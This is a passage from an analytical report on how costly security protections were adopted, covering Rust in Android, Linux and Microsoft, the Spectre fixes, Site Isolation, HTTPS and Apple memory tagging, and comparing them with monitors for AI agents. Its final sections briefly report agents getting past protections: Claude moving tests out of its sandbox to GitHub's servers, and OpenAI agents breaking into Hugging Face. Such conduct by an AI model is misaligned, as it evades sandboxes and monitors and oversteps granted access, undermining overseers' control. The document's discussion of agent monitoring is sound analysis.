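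Developers need training only once, and the other burdens shrink as they replace old code. A garbage collector would have slowed the program every time it ran.

### Android's falling count of memory flaws

Google has published the best evidence on what happens after a large project changes languages. Its Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and announced support for Rust in 2021. The figures below come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) and *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), and from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

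| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% |

The number of memory-safety flaws is a better measure than their share of all flaws. The figures imply that about 70 of 293 flaws in 2019 were unrelated to memory, compared with about 151 of 236 in 2022, so the share fell partly because Google recorded more flaws of other kinds. Even so, the number of memory-safety flaws fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024, if the flaws were counted the same way in each post.

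Because memory-safety flaws are unusually dangerous, a simple count understates how much their decline matters. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's flaws but 86% of those Google rated critical.

Rust can't explain most of the early decline. About three quarters of the decline had happened by 2022, when Rust made up only 21% of the new low-level code in Android 13. Google was also writing more of Android in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too, and adding new protections to its existing C and C++. Google acknowledges that correlation doesn't prove causation, but argues that other projects with the same protections saw no similar change. The choice of languages was therefore probably a major cause, though not the only one.

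### Leaving the old code alone

Google achieved this without rewriting most of Android. It relied on the fact that programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. If flaws survive for an average of *λ* years, then the number left after *t* years is roughly:

remaining flaws = original flaws × *e*^(−*t*/*λ*)

In a simulation, Google assumed that flaws last an average of 2.5 years. If the number of flaws decays exponentially at that rate, *e*^(−2), or about 14%, of the original flaws remain after five years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. An outside study found longer lifetimes, which reduce the ratio to 3.4.

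If new C++ contains one memory-safety flaw per thousand lines, a rate that many Android components have exceeded, 100,000 new lines would contain 100 flaws. The same amount of five-year-old code would contain 14–29. Writing the new code in Rust would therefore prevent roughly three to seven times as many flaws as rewriting the old code. It would also take much less extra work, since somebody has to write the new code anyway. By using Rust for new code, Google could concentrate its effort where most of the danger was, without having to judge each line separately.

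The reasoning depends on undiscovered flaws becoming rare. AI models with strong hacking skills may find many that people missed, which would make rewriting old code more worthwhile.

### Whether Rust also made programmers faster

By 2025, Google's programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, so Vander Stoep could compare how development went in the two languages.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
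|---|---|
| Revisions to a change before approval | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes that Google had to withdraw | About a quarter as many |
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | 0.2, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++ |

The last row implies a 5,000-fold difference, although Google claims only "more than 1000x". The 0.2 is based on one flaw in about five million lines, and Google caught that flaw before release. With only one flaw to count, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

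The comparison also favours Rust in ways this calculation ignores. Android had only 1.5 million lines of Rust in 2022, so most of the code is recent, and people have had less time to find its flaws. The C and C++ figure is historical, and Google's examples of components with high rates include media and Bluetooth software, which handle data from untrusted sources. These biases could explain a good deal of the difference, but probably not most of it.

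The flaw Google caught was in an unsafe block. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Android's existing memory protection would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw, so Google has kept that protection instead of relying on Rust alone.

The figures on speed are harder to interpret because nobody assigned the work at random. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's Android programmers, many of whom use both languages. But teams may use Rust more often for new, self-contained components, which are easier to review than changes to old C++ that other code depends on. Programmers who learned Rust early may also be more skilled or more enthusiastic than average. The gap in review time was clearest for large changes and slight for small ones. Google could test more directly whether Rust is the cause by comparing the same programmers' work on similar new components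 in each language.

Rust at least doesn't seem to have slowed these teams down once they had learned it. Vander Stoep calls the savings in review modest and considers the drop in withdrawn changes more important, because a faulty change can hold up several other teams.

### Microsoft's slow change

Microsoft started exploring Rust publicly in 2019. Its security staff wanted fewer memory errors, but in an internal survey, teams that had adopted Rust most often gave "correctness" as their reason, meaning that the language catches many kinds of mistake before the program runs. In 2022, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Azure CTO hails 'most loved' Rust*, Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, urged the industry to stop using C and C++ for new projects that can't use a garbage-collected language.

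Microsoft now gives Rust the same level of internal support as C++, C# and TypeScript. However, the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, by a Microsoft engineer, says that C++ still dominates there after decades of development. A dedicated team connected Rust to Microsoft's existing C++ compiler technology so that the two languages could work together, and more than 100 of the company's repositories use the result. Few companies could pay for such a project, so smaller developers have to rely on tools that others make.

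### The dispute in Linux

Linux, the operating system kernel that Android and most servers use, accepted its first Rust code in version 6.1, released in December 2022. Its developers called this an experiment to find out whether Rust was worth the technical and social tradeoffs.

The social problems of adding Rust to Linux proved difficult. In January 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintains the code that lets devices read and write memory directly, rejected a Rust layer that would have let Rust drivers use that code. He thought spreading a second language through the core of the kernel would make Linux impossible to maintain. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reported that the Rust developers had offered to maintain the layer themselves and had already placed it outside Hellwig's directory. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, settled the dispute in *Rust kernel policy* (2025), telling Hellwig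 that the change hadn't touched the code Hellwig maintained and was "literally just another user of it".

The two sides were arguing about who would do the extra work that the protection required. Users would benefit from safer drivers, but a volunteer who changes C code might break dependent Rust code that they can't read. A company can pay its staff to learn Rust, but an open-source project has to persuade each maintainer to learn it or assign the extra work to somebody else.

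In December 2025 the Linux kernel's leading developers declared the experiment with Rust over. DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025) quotes Miguel Ojeda, the leader of the Rust for Linux project, as saying that "Rust is here to stay", though much work remained. daily.dev's *The state of the kernel Rust experiment* adds that the graphics developers planned to require Rust for new drivers within a year.

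Kernel developers still disagree about how much Rust will achieve. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, as estimating that Rust would have prevented 80% of the kernel's past security flaws. At the same conference, Torvalds said that Rust fixes "a few easy bugs" but not errors of logic. Both could be right, because easy mistakes may make up most of the flaws while errors of logic cause some of the worst ones.

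### Official pressure came late

The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. In December 2023, CISA and its partners published guidance urging executives to release a "memory safe roadmap", including a date after which their companies would write new code only in such languages. The White House also called for their use in early 2024, and Stack Overflow's *In Rust we trust* (2024) asked readers whether their favourite language was now a matter of national security.

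CISA acknowledged in its guidance that the extra work may seem like "an unwelcomed tax on the development team", but argued that memory errors already burden developers and their customers. It advised companies to start with small new projects, as Google had, and to prioritize security-critical code once they have the skills.

The guidance was voluntary, and it came after the main decisions. Google had changed course around 2019, Microsoft was promoting Rust that year, and Linux had its first Rust code by the end of 2022. Much of the influence ran from industry to government. CISA based its case partly on flaw counts from Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, and thanked Microsoft for contributing to the guidance.

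### Adoption in 2026 and translation by AI

Rust is now common in new low-level code, but older systems are still mostly written in C and C++. Botmonster Tech summarized the status of several projects at the end of October.

| Project | Rust code | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Android | About 5 million lines | Large amounts of C and C++ |
| Linux 7.3 | 120,019 lines, 0.39% of the total | Nearly all of the kernel's C |
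| Windows | Small parts, such as some graphics code | Nearly everything else; no full rewrite planned |
| Ubuntu 26.10 | All the core command-line utilities | The rest of the system, including the Linux kernel |

More than half of the Rust in Linux is copied from outside libraries, so the kernel's own Rust code is only about 56,000 lines.

AI agents may make it more practical to rewrite old code. Botmonster Tech reports that agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Microsoft needed about six months to move 154,000 lines of a text-drawing component from C++ to Rust, or roughly 850 lines a day. The comparison is crude because it ignores the number of people involved and any repairs after the translation. But if a rewrite that once took years now takes weeks, Google's reasons for leaving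 old code alone become much weaker.

Otte-Witte (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *All code will converge on Rust* that if AI makes code equally cheap to write in every language, developers will choose the one that produces the best systems. His company sells Rust consulting, so he has an interest in that prediction. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, also considers Rust a very good fit for AI agents. One likely reason is that an agent can keep correcting its code until the compiler accepts it, without waiting for a person to find the memory errors.

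Translated code still has to be checked, even when translating it takes little effort. Ubuntu's developers replaced long-established C utilities with Rust versions, and an outside audit of the new code found 113 issues. None was a memory error, but 44 were serious enough to receive entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. One let a command bypass the safeguard against deleting the whole system. Ubuntu kept the old versions of three file commands for an extra release while its developers fixed more problems. Developers had fixed many logic errors in the C programs over decades of use, and the rewrite introduced new ones that Rust's compiler couldn't catch. Fast AI translation could introduce such errors on a larger scale if a project's tests are poor.

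Developers also rewrite programs for reasons other than memory safety. GitHub moved more than 800,000 lines of its Copilot software from TypeScript, which was already memory-safe, to Rust. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, improved performance by up to 25% with a new Rust system. Counting all such projects as security work would exaggerate how much developers will give up for security.

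At Microsoft, one engineer's stated ambition went further than the company's commitment. In December 2025, Galen Hunt announced a goal of removing all C and C++ from the company by 2030, using AI for much of the translation. Within days, Hunt described the work as a research project, and Microsoft denied that it planned to rewrite Windows 11 with AI.

### Which causes mattered most

Reducing the slowdown from memory-safe languages mattered most for their adoption in operating systems and browsers. Memory errors had made up about 70% of Microsoft's security flaws since at least 2006, and safe languages were available throughout, but developers wouldn't accept the slowdown in their most demanding programs. They began to switch within a few years of getting a safe language without that slowdown. They accepted weeks of training and years of work on tools, which were temporary, much more readily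 than a permanent loss of speed, of which they would tolerate almost none.

Visible harm from memory flaws made switching languages worthwhile, especially for companies that had to deal with the harm themselves. Google says it changed Android's direction because memory flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. But harm alone had mainly led developers to add more testing, training and sandboxes. Heartbleed was famous in 2014, yet the large projects still took about five years to start adopting memory-safe languages.

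Productivity was probably the main reason Java and similar languages spread, and their users accepted slower programs in return. It played a smaller part in Google's decision to adopt Rust. Vander Stoep describes the faster development as the biggest surprise, so Google can't have been counting on it at the start. Faster development gives teams a reason to keep using Rust, and it may have been the main reason to start for the Microsoft teams that chose Rust for correctness.

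Official pressure had the least influence on the early decisions. It may have helped engineers at other companies persuade their managers, but it carried no deadlines or penalties, so a company that found the change too expensive could ignore it.

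## Other costly security measures, and how far the comparison holds

Rust spread in operating systems and browsers because it gave developers memory safety without a permanent slowdown. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) reviewed 30 years of defences for C and C++ programs to estimate how much slowdown developers would accept. They concluded that defences adding more than roughly 10% to running time rarely come into wide use. Some people put the limit at 5%, and the rules of a Microsoft security contest support that figure.

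### Where the 10% rule comes from

Szekeres and colleagues compared each defence's overhead with whether developers had adopted it. Most of the overhead figures come from the designers themselves, who tested their own defences on programs that keep the processor busy.

| Defence | What it does | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page permissions | Stop attackers from changing code or running data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
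| Address randomisation | Puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | Detect some changes to the record of where a program should return | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of that record | 5% | 12% | No |
| Full address randomisation on 32-bit Linux | Moves the main program as well as its libraries | 10% | 26% | No |
| Write Integrity Testing | Limits which data each instruction can overwrite | 10% | 25% | No |
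| Data space randomisation | Encrypts the program's variables | 15% | 30% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | Blocks jumps to unexpected parts of the program | 16% | 45% | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | Keeps memory addresses within the right block of data | 60% | 127% | No |
| Data-flow integrity | Checks which instruction last changed a piece of data | 104% | 155% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | Enforces full memory safety | 116% | 300% | No |

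The real limit could have been lower than 10%, because every defence in use had an average slowdown of about zero and the smallest slowdown among the unused defences was 5%. Szekeres and colleagues observe that developers adopted only defences with negligible overhead. They also call the figures rough estimates, because the defences' designers used different computers and programs.

Some defences failed for reasons other than speed. Write Integrity Testing and control-flow integrity didn't work properly with existing libraries. Szekeres and colleagues blame this incompatibility for the failure of both defences, because they consider the overheads fairly low. Most industry experts also thought it impractical to edit a program's source code to add a defence, and false alarms that crashed working programs were unacceptable.

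Full address randomisation gives the clearest evidence of how a loss of speed affects whether developers adopt a security measure. Most versions of Linux randomised the memory addresses of libraries but not of the main program, to avoid a 10% slowdown. The slowdown is much smaller on 64-bit processors, and Ubuntu turned on full randomisation for them by default in 2016.

In *Memory Safe C/C++*, the computer scientist John Regehr offers two explanations for why developers refuse such slowdowns. The slowdown may do more harm than the attacks it would prevent, or developers may only act as if it does because the slowdown is immediate and the attacks come later. If the second explanation is right, developers will give up too little for safety even when they would suffer the whole loss themselves.

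### Site Isolation in Chrome

Google accepted a larger overhead for Chrome, but in memory instead of speed. Chrome sometimes ran pages from different websites in the same process, so a malicious page that got around the browser's rules could read another site's passwords. Site Isolation gives each site its own process, and the operating system keeps the processes apart. According to Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018), the extra processes increase Chrome's total memory use by about 10–13%.

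That is consistent with the 10% rule, which concerns running time, because Site Isolation barely slowed page loading overall. Szekeres and colleagues had found that extra memory was much less of a problem for most programs, even when a defence doubled memory use.

By July 2018 Google had turned on Site Isolation for 99% of Chrome's desktop users. It presented the change as a response to Spectre, a set of processor flaws disclosed that January, but its engineers had been working on the protection for several years. The protection was nearly ready when Spectre gave Google an urgent reason to deploy it.

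Because Site Isolation put sites in separate processes, Google also planned to give web developers back precise clocks on desktop computers, along with a related feature for sharing memory. Browser makers had responded to Spectre by reducing the precision of the clocks that web pages could use, since attackers need to measure tiny differences in time.

Users can turn Site Isolation off unless their employer enforces it, but the option is on a page of experimental settings and is labelled "not recommended". Google was more cautious on phones, which have less memory. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, from version 77, Chrome on Android isolated only sites that users log into, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. This reduced the overhead to 3–5%.

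### The Meltdown and Spectre fixes

Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, came from a technique that makes processors faster. A processor guesses what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, describes how an attacker can exploit this:

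1. The attacker repeatedly makes a program perform a check that succeeds, so the processor learns to expect success.
2. The attacker then supplies a value that should fail the check. The processor guesses wrongly and briefly reads secret data.
3. The secret determines which item the processor loads into the cache. By timing how quickly it can read different items, the attacker works out the secret.

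Nearly every computer was vulnerable to Spectre and Meltdown, and the makers of processors and operating systems issued fixes that reduced performance by very different amounts. The table combines Behrens's measurements with figures from Microsoft's *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems*, *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Torvalds's *STIBP by default.. Revert?* (2018), and Schneier's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025).

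| Fix and type of work | Slowdown | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Linux's main Meltdown fix | 0–2.6% | Left it on by default |
| Windows 10 on PCs from 2016 | Under 10% | Left the fixes on by default |
| Linux, work that constantly calls the kernel | Over 30% on older processors, under 3% on newer ones | Left the fixes on by default |
| JavaScript in Firefox | About 20% on old and new processors | Left the fixes on by default |
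| STIBP, a Spectre fix in Linux | Up to 50% on some work | Made it selective within weeks |
| Spectre fixes in Intel's graphics computing software on Ubuntu | Up to 20% | Removed them in 2025 |

Several of these fixes slowed some kinds of work by more than 10% and still stayed on. Most PC users noticed a much smaller slowdown than the worst figures. Developers also had a stronger reason to accept the slowdown than they had for earlier defences, because without the fixes they would have left a publicly known hole in a barrier that their customers already relied on.

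Even so, STIBP slowed computers too much for developers to leave it on for everyone. Many processors run two programs on one core at the same time, and STIBP prevents one from influencing the processor's guesses about the other. Linux developers enabled it for everyone in November 2018 and added it to older versions still receiving updates. Torvalds objected that nobody had mentioned how much it slowed computers, and that people who really cared about the danger had already stopped running two programs on one core. *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) reports that developers withdrew it from most of those older versions and prepared a replacement that protects only programs that request it or run in a certain kind of sandbox. Another senior developer promised to require performance measurements before accepting any future fix.

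Linux users can turn off all the processor fixes with one setting. Larabel (2021), in *Is It Worthwhile Running Intel Alder Lake With mitigations=off?*, says some do so for speed, particularly on older Intel processors. This can be reasonable for a computer that runs only trusted software. *On optimising cost and value in compute systems for radio astronomy* (2018) estimates that the fixes reduced the value of a computing system by 5–10%, and that its operators could recover most of that loss if they accepted a "trivially exploitable" system.

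Linux's developers now encourage this kind of choice. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* advises administrators to consider which attacks could affect their computers and disable the fixes for the rest. Linux's default protection is also incomplete, because it lets programs share cores, which some attacks require. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, described the slowdown from complete protection as unacceptable in realistic use.

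Ubuntu's decision in 2025 had a different justification. Intel and Ubuntu's developer, Canonical, agreed that the Linux kernel already prevented the attacks, so further protection in the graphics software wasn't worth the lost speed, and Schneier shared their view.

Better hardware was the main reason the slowdown shrank for work that relies on the kernel. Newer processors avoid some flaws, so they don't need the slow software fixes for them. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) finds a broader shift from software to hardware defences, partly because the hardware ones tend to be faster. JavaScript didn't benefit in the same way, because even the newest processors Behrens tested still had the flaws responsible for its slowdown.

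### HTTPS and the work of setting it up

HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, stopped needing much computing power long before most websites used it. In 2010 the Google engineer Adam Langley reported that encryption took less than 1% of the processor time on the servers handling Gmail's connections, and that Google had needed no extra machines. Yet in late 2015 only about 40% of the pages people loaded in Firefox used HTTPS.

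The remaining obstacle was mostly the money and work involved in getting a certificate, which a website needs to prove its identity. Site owners usually had to buy one, install it and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the process. By early 2020, the share of pages using HTTPS had reached about 80%.

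Free certificates were one of several causes of the rise in HTTPS. Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013 had made encryption seem more urgent, and in 2014 Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results. In July 2018 Chrome started labelling all unencrypted sites "Not secure". These pressures came at about the same time, so the rise in HTTPS doesn't show how much each contributed. But encryption already took very little computing power, and that clearly hadn't been enough to make HTTPS widespread.

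Website owners decided whether to use HTTPS, and they could keep an unencrypted site if they accepted the warning. Visitors couldn't turn HTTPS off on a site that required it, though few had any reason to.

### Memory protection in Apple's chips

Apple spent about five years on a hardware defence against memory errors. Its *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, describes how the system gives each small block of memory a secret tag. A program must present the matching tag to use that block. If an attacker makes a program read past the end of one block into the next, the tags don't match and the program stops.

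The tags take up memory and space on the chip, and they slow the processor. Apple limited the slowdown by using software to keep different types of data apart and using tags only for smaller blocks that this method can't protect. It knew where it would use tags before it finished designing the chip, so it could build in enough capacity to check them. Apple says the effect on performance is minimal but gives no percentage, so outsiders can't compare it with the 10% rule.

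The protection is always on for the iPhone's kernel and more than 70 other processes. Developers of other apps can choose whether to use it. Apple offers the full system only on devices with A19, M5 or later processors, so people with older devices have to replace them to get it.

Apple's main reason was mercenary spyware. Governments use it against a small number of people, and it can cost millions of dollars to develop. Most iPhone owners will never face an attack of this kind, but everyone who buys a new phone pays for the protection. A company can therefore accept considerable expense to prevent rare attacks, at least when it can spread the cost over many customers and its reputation depends on security.

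Google has been more cautious with a similar technology, memory tagging, which it provides to Android users who join its Advanced Protection Program. A Google spokesperson told Consumer Reports that Android combines immediate and delayed checks to preserve performance (*Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*). Apple rejected delayed checks because they give an attacker time to act.

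### Where agents differ

A Rust compiler can rule out a whole class of errors, but a monitor only makes an agent's harmful actions less likely to succeed. Developers have accepted uncertain protection before. Address randomisation fails if an attacker discovers the right address, but it spread widely because it added almost no overhead. The most complete defence in the 2013 survey more than doubled running time and went unused. Agent developers may similarly prefer a low-overhead monitor that misses some attacks to a design like CaMeL. The uncertainty is more dangerous with agents, though. A wrong guess at a memory address often crashes the program, which can alert its owner, while a harmful action that a monitor allows may leave no sign of the failure.

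Agents can tolerate false alarms better than ordinary programs can, because an agent can often try another approach instead of crashing.

Protecting an agent also adds a cost to every task. Programmers learn Rust once, but a monitor has to check each new action. The Spectre fixes also used extra computing power continually, but most people had spare capacity on computers they already owned. An agent's extra tokens add to the user's or the AI company's bill each time.

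Agents sometimes find a way around their protections while trying to finish a task, as Claude did when it moved tests out of its sandbox and onto GitHub's servers. With a faulty C program, an attacker has to find the way around. A more capable agent may be better at getting past its protections, so a developer may have to keep strengthening them to maintain the same level of safety, whereas Rust's guarantees don't weaken when a program gains new features.

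The 10% rule is least useful for protections that remove abilities. A program that runs 10% slower can still do all its work, but an agent that fails 10% more tasks leaves those tasks to a person. In a small example of this problem, browser makers responded to Spectre by removing web pages' access to precise clocks, and Google planned to restore it as soon as it had a protection that used more memory instead. Companies that sell agents have an even stronger reason to look for such substitutes, because customers buy agents to act on emails and web pages.

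Agents also change much faster than processors or operating systems. It took several generations of hardware to remove most of the slowdown from Spectre fixes for kernel-heavy work, whereas Anthropic got its constitutional classifiers to run with little extra compute in less than a year. Overhead that would once have delayed adoption for a decade may therefore shrink quickly. But builders may also replace a model before they have learned how well a protection works with it, and a new model can fail in ways the old one didn't.

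### Where the comparison holds

Default settings matter in both cases, especially when users barely notice the downsides. Chrome's users got Site Isolation without needing to understand it, and users of Claude Code now get a monitor in much the same way. But people try to turn a protection off when it gets in their way. Some Linux users disabled the processor fixes for speed, just as many programmers have bypassed permission prompts to avoid interruptions.

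A demonstrated danger can persuade companies to extend protections they already have. Google had nearly finished Site Isolation when researchers disclosed Spectre, and OpenAI was already monitoring some of its agents before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. After the break-in, OpenAI accepted a monitoring overhead of about 20%, which, like the overhead accepted for the Spectre fixes, was more than the usual 10%. Spectre was easier to deal with in one respect, because researchers warned the industry before any known attack had caused widespread harm.

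A few dominant companies can protect a great many people. Google, Microsoft and Apple each changed the security of millions of devices by changing their own products, and most agents today rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Apple also benefited from designing both its chips and its operating system. An AI company that makes both the model and the agent software has a similar advantage, because it can build probes into the model that add little computation.

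Nearly all these measures spread partly because they became less of a burden, but the burden wasn't always computing. HTTPS still needed free certificates and automatic renewal long after encryption had stopped requiring much computing power. Many users' complaints about agent sandboxes likewise concern logins, networks and shared files, so faster startup would do little to satisfy those users.

Developers also reduced the overhead of security protections by applying them selectively. Linux limited STIBP to certain programs, Chrome on Android isolated only sites with logins, and Apple tagged only small blocks of memory. Agent developers can likewise add extra checks only to agents that handle payments or live databases, though a dangerous action is often harder to recognise than a website with a login page.
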